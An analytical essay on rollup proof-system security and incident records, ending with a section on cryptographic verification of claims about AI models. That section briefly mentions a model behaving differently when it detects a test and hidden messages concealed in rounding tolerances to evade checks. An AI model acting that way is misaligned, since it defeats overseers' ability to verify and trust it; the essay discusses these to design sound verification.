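*p* combines the chance that the system has a serious soundness bug with the chance that an attacker finds and uses it before anyone fixes it. The first chance seems high. Besides the 2026 flaws in SP1, OpenVM and Miden, *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (Sheoran and Wik, 2026) describes a verifier that never validated four of the prover's commitments, the short values meant to bind the prover to its data. A dishonest prover could have forged a proof of any false statement on Dusk, a live privacy network whose token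 had a market value of about $60 million.

Aztec is the clearest example of critical problems recurring in one team's releases. These were alpha releases, but people had money in them. Aztec launched V5 of its network on 21 July 2026, partly to resolve critical issues in V4. Six days later, an AI-assisted audit found a critical flaw in V5's proof system, according to Aztec Network's *Alpha V5 Proving System Vulnerability*.

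Nobody has a proper count of live proof systems, so *p* has to be estimated from assumptions. Suppose a fifth of them have a serious bug, and defenders find bugs ten times as fast as attackers. Attackers would then find a given bug first about 9% of the time, making *p* about 1.8%. To bring *p* down to 0.0024%, defenders would have to be about 8,200 times as fast, or only about one system in 3,700 could have a serious bug. Both seem very unlikely for software that changes every few months.

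Audits lower the first part, though by an unknown amount. *Aztec Labs Announces Our Largest-Ever Bug Bounty of $450,000* (Wu, 2023) describes a bug that extensive auditing missed in Aztec Connect, an earlier Aztec Labs rollup. The constraints on a division didn't restrict the remainder enough, much as in RISC Zero's faulty division of 7 by 5, so a dishonest operator could have changed how much a user got back. Counting an audit's findings can also mislead, because bugs can combine. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two bugs that together let someone produce false proofs. An auditor who had found only one might have rated it as minor.

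An unclaimed bounty is also some evidence that the code has no serious bug. If a team offers $450,000 and nobody comes forward, probably no honest researcher who has looked knows of one. It is much weaker evidence that no thief knows of one, because a thief who could take $100 million from the bridge has little reason to settle for the bounty.

### Why quiet years prove so little

Rollup teams often point to their security record. If a rollup has a chance *p* of a theft each year, the chance of seeing none in *n* rollup-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some value *v*, we need about 3/*v* rollup-years without a theft. For *v* = 0.0024%, that is about 123,000 rollup-years, or almost 2,500 years for fifty rollups.

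Fifty rollups with five perfect years each would give 250 rollup-years, enough to suggest that *p* is below about 1.2% a year. Kiepuszewski counted almost 50 rollups in November 2024, but many were recent and most chains had no proof system to test. Rollups that share a verifier also don't provide separate evidence about it. And the calculation assumes that attackers won't improve, which is hard to believe now that AI tools can find bugs that human auditors missed.

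It may not even be clear whether a rollup has gone years without an attack. Aztec's contributors said they couldn't determine whether anyone had exploited the V5 flaw, because the system doesn't keep the information needed to tell a forged transaction from an ordinary one. By contrast, Scroll fixed a flaw in its verifier in November 2026 and says that the 748 finalizations made while the flaw was present used regular proofs, EconoTimes reports.

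Code can also fail years after its launch. Aztec's private payment network zk.money launched in 2021 and Aztec Connect in 2022, according to Aztec Network. In June 2026, thieves took about $2 million from each of two Aztec contracts that the company had retired in 2022 and 2023 and that nobody could change, according to Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week* (2026). The contracts' record up to May 2026 would have suggested that they were safe.

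### A label for tested code

In May 2025, Daniel Wang, founder of the Loopring Foundation, proposed adding the label "BattleTested" to Stage 2 rollups that had proved themselves in use. Buterin's essay grew out of his reply to Wang. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin highlights risk of weak proof systems in Ethereum Layer-2 rollout* gives Wang's definition. The rollup's current code and configuration must have been live on Ethereum for more than six months and have consistently secured over $100 million, with at least $50 million of that in ether and major stablecoins.

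The minimum for ether and stablecoins presumably stops a project from reaching $100 million with its own thinly traded token. Requiring the record to cover the current code is sensible, since users can learn little about a new verifier from its predecessor's record.

But six months is very short. Suppose half of all rollups are perfectly sound and the other half each have a 50% chance of a theft every year. About 71% of the bad ones would get through six months without a theft, so the share of sound rollups among those with the label would rise only from 50% to 59%. After five years, it would be 97%. A longer wait would filter out terrible systems quite well, though it still wouldn't be enough to distinguish a system with a *p* of 0.5% from one with a *p* of 0.0024%.

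Few rollups go that long without changing their code. Base replaced its whole proof system in May 2026 and its ZK programs in July and September, so it couldn't have earned the label that autumn, even though it held far more than $100 million. The required period would restart with every upgrade, including bug fixes, so a team close to earning the label might put off a small repair.

### Measuring proof systems instead of rollups

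Buterin agreed with Wang that a proof system's quality matters as well as the rollup's stage. He asked sites such as L2BEAT to publish audits and measures of maturity next to each stage, preferably for each proof system rather than each rollup, so that people could reuse the results. Base and the four other chains that use the same SP1 verifier code could then rely on one assessment of it, although the program each chain proves would still need to be checked separately.

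Kiepuszewski promised in November 2024 that L2BEAT would spend the next year examining source code, circuits and trusted setups to make sure that proof systems were sound and complete. One result is a public catalog of proof systems. L2BEAT's *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog* defines the color ratings for setup ceremonies. A yellow rating requires at least 30 contributions, an open invitation to the public, and published code, contributions and participant identifiers. Green requires at least 150 contributions. L2BEAT admits that these cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. It initially rated the Groth16 ceremony for SP1 red because Succinct had run it privately with too few contributions.

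The ratings cover only the theft of a secret from the ceremony. They don't estimate how many bugs are left, and neither do the rules on published code that L2BEAT added in February 2026.

The Ethereum Foundation's tool soundcalc estimates a zkVM's security in bits from its parameters and the best known mathematical bounds. Kadianakis set targets of 100 bits by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of that year, without relying on unproven conjectures. At 100 bits, the chance of forging a proof by luck is too small to noticeably increase *p*. But this holds only if the software correctly implements the mathematics, because a missing constraint can let an attacker prove a false statement even in a zkVM with 128-bit security.

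Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that the code matches its specification, is the only kind of evidence here that could plausibly justify a *p* of 0.0024%. It covers every input and doesn't depend on waiting for attackers. Kadianakis hopes that zkVM designs will settle enough by the end of 2026 for teams to verify the critical parts, because code that keeps changing is hard to verify. Aztec has formally verified selected parts of Tierra, the version that replaced V5, but Zac Williamson, the Aztec Foundation's chief executive, still "can't rule out" bugs in it, according to EconoTimes. A mistake in the specification, or in a part that nobody has verified, would be enough to cause one.

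### With and without an override

If *p* can't be shown to be close to 0.0024%, the case for Stage 2 has to rest on the danger that a council fails as a whole. There is even less evidence about that. Suppose ten councils have each served for three years without a theft. By the same reasoning as for quiet rollups, those 30 council-years suggest only that the yearly chance is below about 10%. That record is consistent with both a 2% and a 0.01% chance of losing the whole council, but if *p* is 1%, a team should drop its override at 2% and keep it at 0.01%.

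Using two proof systems makes it easier to justify removing the override. In the earlier example, two systems that each failed 5% of the time, with a tenth of their failures in common, passed a false root 0.7% of the time. That rate is still nearly 300 times too high for Stage 2 in Buterin's original model, but it is low enough if the whole council has a 1% chance of failing together.

Aztec has run rollups both with and without an override. In an earlier system, a 4-of-7 multisig, the council Buterin assumes at Stage 0, could upgrade the contracts, and a 2-of-8 multisig could pause them. Aztec Network said at the time that it wanted to be able to "hot fix" critical bugs because its technology was so new. V5 had no override, so the repair required a new rollup, and token holders voted to switch to it on 26 October 2026, according to 品傳媒's *以太坊隱私Layer 2 Aztec推Tierra升級 修補V5嚴重漏洞、證明速度翻倍* (2026).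 That was 91 days after the discovery and 80 days after Aztec publicly told users to treat their money as exposed. A spokesperson said that the whole network had to move together because no central operator could change it alone, and expected future repairs to be faster.

Scroll's team, which can upgrade its contracts with a 3-of-4 multisig, received its bug report on 3 November 2026 and had a repaired verifier in place on 10 November. The multisig allows such fast repairs, but it also lets any three of the four signers take the deposits at any time.

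A council could avoid some of this trade-off by keeping its full powers for the first months of each new version and then losing them automatically. If the chance of losing the whole council is 1% a year, three months of council control add about 0.25 percentage points of risk, but allow quick repairs while reviewers are finding the most obvious bugs. Three months would have covered the V5 flaw, which turned up within a week, but not the remainder bug in Aztec Connect, which a researcher found in September 2023, at least eight months after launch.

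## What happened when bugs reached live rollups?

OP Mainnet opened its fraud proofs to everyone on 10 June 2024, as Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced. By 17 August, the Optimism Foundation had closed them to outsiders again because audits had found unexploited flaws in the code that resolves disputes. ZKsync, Scroll and Polygon have had bugs that could have let someone take every deposit, and there too an honest person found the bug first. These incidents are therefore better evidence of how well teams repair a rollup than of how well its safeguards would stop a thief.

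### OP Mainnet's return to trusted proposers

In *Upgrade Proposal #10*, Mofi, an engineer at OP Labs, lists twelve flaws found in three audits, including two rated high severity. The first let a dishonest challenger defeat a correct root. If a proposer posted the root for block 13, the challenger could respond with a computation that ran on to block 14, and win. The second flaw was in the simulated processor that settles the last step of a dispute. A program could request memory so that its addresses wrapped around to zero, and overwrite the code being judged. The auditors had no working attack, and OP Labs thought one was infeasible but fixed the flaw anyway.

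The foundation switched the system to its restricted mode, with OP Labs running the only proposer. The switch required no new code because token holders had approved the power to make it along with the fraud proofs, according to a later post in Optimism's *Upgrade Proposal #10* thread. OP Labs scheduled the repair for 11 September, so outsiders were shut out for at least 25 of the system's first 93 days.

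The switch also canceled every pending withdrawal. Someone who was six days into the seven-day wait had to start again and waited 13 days in total. Reopening the system in September reset recent withdrawals a second time.

Instead of switching to trusted proposers, the foundation could have left the system open and canceled any dispute that ended wrongly. Mofi proposed a rule for choosing between these responses. If an attacker must play a dispute to the end, which takes about 300 ether in bonds, OP Labs can publish the flaw and rely on cancellation, because the attacker would lose the bonds. If the attack is cheap, the foundation should switch to trusted proposers before anyone publishes the details. The block-14 trick was cheap, so the rule supports the foundation's decision to switch.

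The same rule led to the opposite decision in a later case. One of the two flaws Optimism disclosed, an oversized input to a signature check, affected live chains as well as test networks. An attacker would have needed the full 300 ether to exploit it, so Optimism left its fraud proofs open and users kept their place in the queue.

OP Labs did not have an outside firm audit the 2024 fixes. Mofi argued that the foundation's powers made it easy to recover from any new bug. A commenter in the thread objected that if the rollup often falls back on trusted proposers, users mostly depend on people, and Stage 1 loses its purpose. The objection is fair because the foundation's powers were being used as a reason to audit less.

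One repair added a limit that later proof systems also had to enforce. OP Labs capped the input to pairing checks at 112,687 bytes, about a hundred times the largest input anyone had used, so that challengers could always finish their proofs. Base, which uses the same software, had a similar limit in 2026, but its new ZK program omitted it. Optimism seems to have learned to look for such bugs earlier. Its *Vulnerability in Kona fallback proof system* (2026) describes three places where a fallback proof system could have produced a different result from the real chain. An audit found them in January 2026, before any chain with open fraud proofs relied on that system, so users were not affected.

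### Bugs that only an insider could use

In September 2023, the security firm ChainLight found that a dishonest prover on zkSync Era could change the transactions in a block and still produce a valid proof. ChainLight found the bug on 15 September and reported it on the 19th, according to ChainCatcher's *The security agency ChainLight received a $50,000 bounty from Matter Labs* (2023). The prover could have taken 100,000 ether, probably worth $190 million. Blockworks' *ChainLight saved zkSync Era from $1.9B exploit* gives the value as $1.9 billion, but that implies a price of $19,000 per ether, about ten times the price at the time.

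Matter Labs, the company behind the rollup, said that a thief would have needed access to its servers or to the private key that signs blocks. The thief would then have had to wait 21 hours before withdrawing anything. Matter Labs fixed the bug and paid ChainLight $50,000, although the finding fell outside its bounty program.

The same autumn, a researcher called LonelySloth found a missing constraint in zkSync Lite, an older rollup. Its transactions store amounts in compressed form, and the constraints didn't require the compressed amount to match the full one, so a prover could pair a small payment with a large credit. Immunefi's *zkSync Insufficient Proof Verification Bugfix Review* dates the report to 5 October and the repair to 7 November. LonelySloth received $200,000.

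ZKsync had another soundness bug in July 2025, in its code for pairing checks. The code had already passed internal review, testing and an outside audit. The system splits a long check across several circuits, each of which hands a running product to the next. A cryptographic commitment is supposed to guarantee that the next circuit starts from the same product, but the developers had left the product out of the commitment. A dishonest prover could therefore substitute another product and make a false check pass.

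Only an operator could have exploited this bug, and by then the delay before a batch became final was three hours instead of 21. In that time, someone would have had to re-run the transactions, notice the false root and get three of the 12 council members to freeze the protocol. If each member has a 50% chance of being reachable in time, the chance of reaching at least three is 98%. If each has a 25% chance, perhaps because it is the middle of the night, it falls to 61%.

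Matter Labs stopped producing proofs rather than rely on the three-hour delay. It did so partly because ZKsync Gateway, a chain on which other chains settle, used the same check to verify their proofs, so a forgery there could have done more damage. The council approved an emergency upgrade on 1 August, five days after the report, and never used its power to freeze. ZK Nation says users suffered no disruption, though stopping the proofs must have delayed any withdrawals that depended on them.

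Polygon zkEVM had a similar weakness. Verichains' *Discovering and Fixing a Critical Vulnerability in Polygon zkEVM* describes a test in which forged proofs set the rollup's state root to zero, erasing all balances and deposits. Here the trusted aggregator was the party that could have carried out such an attack.

### Scroll's five emergency repairs

Scroll has published a report after each of its emergency repairs, which makes it the best-documented rollup of this kind.

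| Repair | Problem | Who noticed | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A soundness bug in OpenVM, and a bridge bug that could create tokens | Axiom, and a bounty hunter | Immediate pause, then an upgrade on 25 April |
| May 2025 | A flaw in the Plonky3 library | The Plonky3 team | 23 days |
| August 2025 | The prover failed on real transactions | Scroll's monitoring | Within a day |
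| February 2026 | Certain inputs could stop finalization | A bounty hunter | About a week |
| November 2026 | Old proofs could support false roots | A bounty hunter | 7 days |

The security council made the first four repairs. In November 2026 the team used its own multisig, because it had abolished the council in June.

A verifier receives a proof together with public inputs, which specify what is being proved, such as the new state root. The November flaw on Scroll allowed someone with no skill in forging proofs to take a valid proof, attach different public inputs and submit it again. The verifier would have accepted any state root, including one that allowed all the deposits to be withdrawn.

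Normally only permitted provers can submit proofs to Scroll. But if no batch becomes final for seven days, the rollup enters an "enforced batch mode" that lets outsiders submit proofs, which protects users if the operator disappears. According to EconoTimes, the rollup never entered this mode while the flaw was live, so outsiders could not exploit it.

That second condition is less reliable than it sounds. Scroll Security Council's *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2026-02-23* (2026) explains that the February bug could make the sequencer and the prover disagree about a transaction containing a certain invalid curve point. The batch would then have been impossible to finalize. If Scroll had had the February and November bugs at the same time, an outsider could have sent such a transaction to cause this completeness failure, waited seven days for the enforced mode to open, and then used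 an old proof to take the deposits.

Scroll would probably have ended the stall in time. In August 2025 it deployed a new verifier contract two hours after the first alert, but it was lucky that the next version of its software was already written and could prove the transactions the old one couldn't.

All 748 batch finalizations in the exposed period used regular proofs, so no outsider used the enforced mode. A permitted prover could still have reused a proof through the regular route. Re-running the posted transactions would show whether that happened.

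In May 2025, the restricted list gave Scroll time to test a repair for more than two weeks on a private copy of the network. The council then checked the repair independently before signing. According to Scroll Security Council, Scroll planned to add safeguards such as a second proof system as it let outsiders run the sequencer and provers.

The list would not have helped with the bridge bug of April 2025. Scroll reports that a recent contract change let an attacker fake a message and create ether on Scroll out of nothing. The contracts would have run as written, so an honest prover would have made a valid proof of a state that included the fake ether. Two or three proof systems would all have proved the same state. Scroll immediately paused the affected gateway, and the council then replaced the faulty code.

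### When Arbitrum's council moved a thief's money

In April 2026, a thief took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a project separate from Arbitrum. Some of it, 30,766 ether worth about $71.1 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum One. There was no bug in the rollup to repair, but the security council used its emergency powers to move the money without the thief's key. It did this in three steps, all within one transaction on Ethereum:

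1. It replaced the inbox contract, which passes messages from Ethereum to the rollup, with a version that accepted an unsigned message in another address's name.
2. It sent a transfer from the thief's address to an address where the ether would stay frozen.
3. It put the original contract back.

The rollup executed the transfer like any other transaction, so the state root that included it was correct under the rollup's rules. No proof system can detect this use of power. The Arbitrum Foundation says only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money. According to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026), the theft had happened over the preceding weekend, so the council took a day or two to act. It froze about a quarter of what the thief had taken.

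The council froze funds again on 30 October, this time from a hack of the exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) puts the amount at 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, together worth about $30 million. In December, token holders voted on giving the money to Binance. The proposal had 160.6 million votes in favor, above the 150 million quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

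In both freezes, the council took money from thieves and let token holders decide who should get it. But the power exists for emergencies, and the council interpreted that purpose very broadly in the second case, where the victim was a large company outside Arbitrum. In *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, the law firm Travers Smith calls the April freeze "surprising and perhaps controversial". In *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, Brooks (2026) asks who controls upgrades. Nine of the council's twelve members can move anybody's balance in the same way, and having done so twice, the council will find it harder to refuse the next victim or a court.

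At Stage 2 the council would lose this power, because a theft from an application produces no conflicting proofs. Arbitrum's users would face less risk from the council, but no one could step in to help them after such a theft.

### Has a false proof ever emptied a rollup?

In these incidents, nobody used a false proof to withdraw funds. The nearest confirmed case is Veil.Cash, which is a small privacy application, not a rollup. An attacker drained 2.9 ether from it in one transaction. Security monitors rescued another 2.025 ether from its other pools, and the attacker later returned the money, according to Rekt's *Default Settings*.

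Such thefts exploit a badly made verification key, the data a verifier uses to check proofs. In one common system, the key contains two values, γ and δ, and the last phase of the setup ceremony is supposed to randomize δ. zkSecurity warns that if γ and δ are equal, the system's soundness "collapses entirely".

Aztec is harder to classify, because the contracts that thieves emptied in June 2026 had been retired long before, and Aztec's contributors can't tell whether anyone exploited the V5 flaw.

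The Ethereum Foundation's warning about the BN254 curve may soon provide a harder test. White notes that the foundation didn't explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. The warning applies to Tornado Cash and two other privacy tools, Railgun, which held about $87 million, and Privacy Pools, which held about $9 million. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), an AI-written news item, also lists certain rollups. A rollup that restricts who can submit proofs and can replace its verifier could respond more easily than Tornado Cash, although moving to a new curve takes more work than adding a missing constraint.

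### The bugs that don't get counted

The public record leaves out bugs that nobody has found, bugs that teams fixed quietly, and bugs that attackers have found but not yet used. It also makes teams that disclose more look worse. Scroll has five emergency reports partly because it discloses its emergencies, and a rollup with none may be safer or may just disclose less.

Many repairs are never counted as incidents. Scroll's *Announcement* of a routine upgrade to OpenVM 1.6.0 lists at least five security flaws, including missing constraints in the circuits for two widely used hash functions. When Succinct fixed an earlier bug in SP1, people argued over how open it had been with users. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes Succinct's fuller explanation as "belated".

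Researchers also keep finding bugs with new methods. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used an automated tool to search Polygon zkEVM for bugs in *Automated Soundness and Completeness Vetting of Polygon zkEVM*, and the bounty program confirmed every bug they submitted as high impact. Successful attacks may also be missing from the record, because Cantina's *The 2026 Guide to Securing ZKPs* describes the failure as one that can be "hard to see in production".

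Seven of the bugs described here could have let a prover pass a false result on zkSync Era, zkSync Lite, ZKsync, Polygon zkEVM or Scroll, and there is no sign that anyone exploited them. These seven aren't a random sample of such bugs, since a bug usually gets a public report because someone honest found it. Even a random sample of seven with no attacks would be consistent with attackers exploiting up to about 35% of all such bugs.

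### Which safeguards protected the deposits?

The table covers the incidents above and Arbitrum's May 2026 repair. For each bug that could have cost users their deposits, it lists the safeguard that did most to keep outsiders from the money until the repair. It leaves out zkSync Lite because Immunefi's review doesn't identify what would have stopped a thief there.

No known attacker tried to exploit any of these bugs, so the last column shows which safeguard users were depending on, not how many thefts it stopped. Users depended on restrictions on who can submit proofs far more often than on any other safeguard, but those restrictions give no protection from the permitted submitters themselves. Council upgrades score zero because they took between a day and several weeks, and something else had to protect the deposits in the meantime. The upgrades were still needed to repair the bugs, and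 one in August 2025 restored withdrawals on Scroll.

No cases are credited to a second proof system either, because none of these rollups required two proof systems to agree when the bugs were live. A second system might have blocked a false root in the six cases credited to restricted provers, but it would not have helped with Scroll's fake ether.

| Safeguard | Times used or in force | Times it was the main protection |
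|---|---|---|
| Restricted list of provers | 6 | 6 |
| Delay that leaves time to cancel or repair | 5 | 2 (Optimism's signature-check flaw, Arbitrum in May 2026) |
| Switch to trusted proposers | 1 | 1 (OP Mainnet in 2024) |
| Pausing a contract or stopping proofs | 2 | 1 (Scroll's bridge bug) |
| Emergency upgrade by a council | 6 | 0 |
| Emergency upgrade by the team alone | 1 | 0 |
| Council freeze of stolen money | 2 | 0, but it froze about $101 million after the thefts |
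| Second proof system | 0 | 0 |

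## Could the same safeguards protect cryptographic checks of claims about AI?

Customers of an AI company usually can't re-run the model that answers them, because the company keeps its weights secret. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can copy the model. Outsiders may still need to check claims such as these:

- this reply came from this model;
- this training run stayed within an agreed limit, such as a maximum amount of computation;
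- this model got this score on this test.

Validity proofs, TEEs and recomputation by a second party can each help check claims about AI. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss these methods, along with physical sensors and formal verification.

### Did this model write this reply?

A company could secretly answer a customer with a cheaper model than the one it promised. To prove that it hasn't, it first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then proves that running those weights on the customer's prompt produces the reply the customer received.

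In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still called such proofs infeasible for large models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve ran on a Llama 4 model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

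*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a 4,096-token run of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the rule for when to stop. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check the random choice, and each of its proofs checks only one token by default. But FlashProve hides the weights. About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal all of them, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

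Other checks require less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the whole computation of a model with 7 billion weights in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens a randomly chosen part of it. An earlier ZK system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on the same model. The newer method gives a weaker guarantee, because cheating in an unopened part can go undetected. In *Maverick* (2026), the customer's computer stores random combinations of the weights and uses them to check the server's multiplications without repeating them. The customer needs 3.3 GB of storage for a model of about 400 GB, and the server does no extra work.

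If a second party has the weights, it can run the model again, but the results may differ because GPUs round, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that results still repeat bit for bit if the verifier knows the chip model, the software, the number format and the batch size (how many requests the GPU processed together). The exceptions were a few GPU routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA chip models on an ordinary processor, and confirmed it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights.

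A TEE can sign a statement that it ran the committed weights. But if the AI company owns the machine, it has the physical access that last year's attacks on Intel and AMD chips required.

### Did this training run stay within its limit?

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models that may pose systemic risk, and relies on companies to report their own totals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cited an estimate that ZK proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose checking random samples instead:

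1. Before training, the company commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of one training step.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results. A device that the auditor installs records fingerprints of the traffic between computers.
3. The auditor picks steps to examine. The company reruns them, and a zkVM proves that the results match both sets of fingerprints.

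Without the auditor's device, a company could invent consistent fingerprints for a computation that never took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the arithmetic repeatable, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that, like FlashProve's test model, use only some of their weights for each token.

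Even a complete record would cover only the computation that went into one model. To show that the company stayed within a limit on all its training, someone must also show that it trained no other models.

### Did the model get this score?

If a company knows the test in advance, it can train the model on the answers. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by keeping the questions secret until the company has committed to the model's weights. The auditor chooses how to score the model before that commitment. The company then proves the score without revealing the weights. In benchmarks of the main operations, proving took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

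The proof applies to the model that customers use only if the company also proves that the replies they receive come from the same committed model. Even a correct score can be misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

| System | Claim | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Reply | 400 billion weights | About 72 times the GPU time of running the model |
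| Sable | Reply | 32 billion weights | 41–50 times as long as running the model |
| zkLLMPoT | Score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Sampling with network devices | Training | 405 billion weights (estimate) | 2–10% of training cost, not yet built |

### When honest checks disagree

*EigenAI* (2026) borrows one safeguard from optimistic rollups, a challenge window during which results can be disputed. An operator publishes an encrypted reply with a signed receipt, and if the result is then disputed, verifiers re-run the request inside TEEs and vote. None of these works adopts the whole set of rollup safeguards, so the comparison below is extrapolated from rollups and was not proposed by any of these researchers.

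A rollup can require two proof systems to agree on a state root because Ethereum's rules allow only one correct answer. The AI checks above don't all compute the same thing. Sable replaces a model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, and this version ranks the same next token highest as the original does at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If the mismatches were independent, a 20-token reply would match completely only about 5% of the time. A company that served the original model but proved the whole-number version would therefore set off constant false alarms, like those OpenZeppelin found in Taiko's detector.

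The company could serve the whole-number version to customers too. On two Qwen3 models, this lowers scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by at most 1.7 percentage points. The company could instead record the details that Cankaya lists, so that a second party can reproduce the original exactly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove replies from normal serving software, but the main demonstration so far took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion weights.

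The other option is to accept small differences. *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether a reply differs from the verifier's own run by more than rounding would explain. The verifier needs the weights and a set of examples from trusted hardware. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) fixes the permitted difference in advance so that nobody can adjust it to suit a result. But any tolerance leaves room to cheat. Cankaya warns that a company could hide messages in the small differences or use the tolerance to conceal extra computation. Exact arithmetic is much safer for a vote between separate checks.

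### Who can contradict a secret model?

Anyone can download a rollup's transactions and compute the correct state root. But if an AI model's weights are secret, only the company that holds them can compute the model's correct reply, so nobody else can produce the second proof that would expose a forged one.

Limiting the number of possible challengers can greatly reduce the chance that anyone checks a reply. Suppose each party able to check a reply independently has a 10% chance of doing so. With 50 such parties, the chance that at least one checks it is 99.5%. With three approved inspectors, it is 27%.

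A second party can recompute the answer without being free to copy the weights. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer re-runs blocks of a secret model inside a TEE and compares the results with the company's records, which again means relying on a chip. Baker and colleagues suggest small computer clusters that rival states secure jointly, which means relying on guards from both sides. Either approach is better than having no second party, but both give weaker assurance than a rollup, where anyone can object without permission.

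### A false proof that passed two checkers

FlashProve has a fast verifier and a slower one written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Both gave the same result on every test proof. Its developers also used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, though Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Trust in Lean proofs depends partly on Lean's kernel, the core program that is supposed to reject invalid steps.

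*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a false proof got past Lean's official kernel and a second checker in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The "disproof" contained none of the placeholders that Lean allows for unfinished steps, and the kernel accepted it.

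Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", which no sound system can prove. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The bug involved definitions nested inside other definitions. The kernel builds a helper version of these, which left out any parameter that wasn't used in certain places, so the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter. Lean's normal interface would have caught the error, but an author can bypass the interface and send a definition straight to the kernel.

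Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. nanoda checked the parameter that the kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It didn't verify the type name in an expression that extracts a field from a record. The proof put an expression that this old version wrongly accepted in the parameter that the kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came a week before the report of the kernel bug.

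A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because Mario Carneiro, who wrote it, had ported that part from the official code. Carneiro is building a formal proof that the checker is correct, but the proof didn't yet cover that part. De Moura says finishing the proof would have exposed the bug.

Adding a third checker and accepting a majority vote can make a false proof more likely to pass if the third checker copies one of the others. Requiring both the official kernel and the updated nanoda to accept a proof would have kept the false one out. A 2-of-3 vote that added lean4lean would probably have accepted it, because lean4lean is a port of the official kernel and the two would have outvoted nanoda.

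Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Either way, publishing a bug in one checker gives attackers half of what they need until everyone has updated. A public proof-checking site now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily. A rollup under a 30-day upgrade delay couldn't update that quickly, and rival governments that had to approve each update might take even longer.

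A separate checker is still very useful. After the incident, an AI specialized in cybersecurity found more bugs in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

A check can also fail because the reference it relies on is wrong, and a second check may rely on the same reference. Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied this problem for safety-critical software in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In their example, one line of evidence, or "leg", is a series of tests without a failure, and the other is a formal proof that the program matches its specification. The tests need an oracle to determine whether each output is correct, and a mistake in the specification makes a mistake in the oracle more likely.

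In one reasonably plausible case, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. If the two legs had been independent and equally strong, 10% doubt might have fallen to about 1%. Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg that fully supports the claim can reduce confidence in it.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 claims about AI models, half of them true, and a 10% chance in each case that someone has corrupted the reference. With a good reference, check A passes every true claim, check B passes only a fifth of them because rounding usually prevents an exact match, and neither passes any false claims. With a corrupt reference, both checks pass every claim.

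| Result | True claims | False claims | Confidence that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| B passes | 140 | 50 | 74% |
| A and B both pass | 140 | 50 | 74% |

On its own, a pass from B raises confidence from 50% to 74%. But after a pass from A, the same result lowers confidence from 91% to 74%, because a pass from B is much more likely when the reference is corrupt. An inspector who gets an unexpectedly perfect match should therefore examine the reference.

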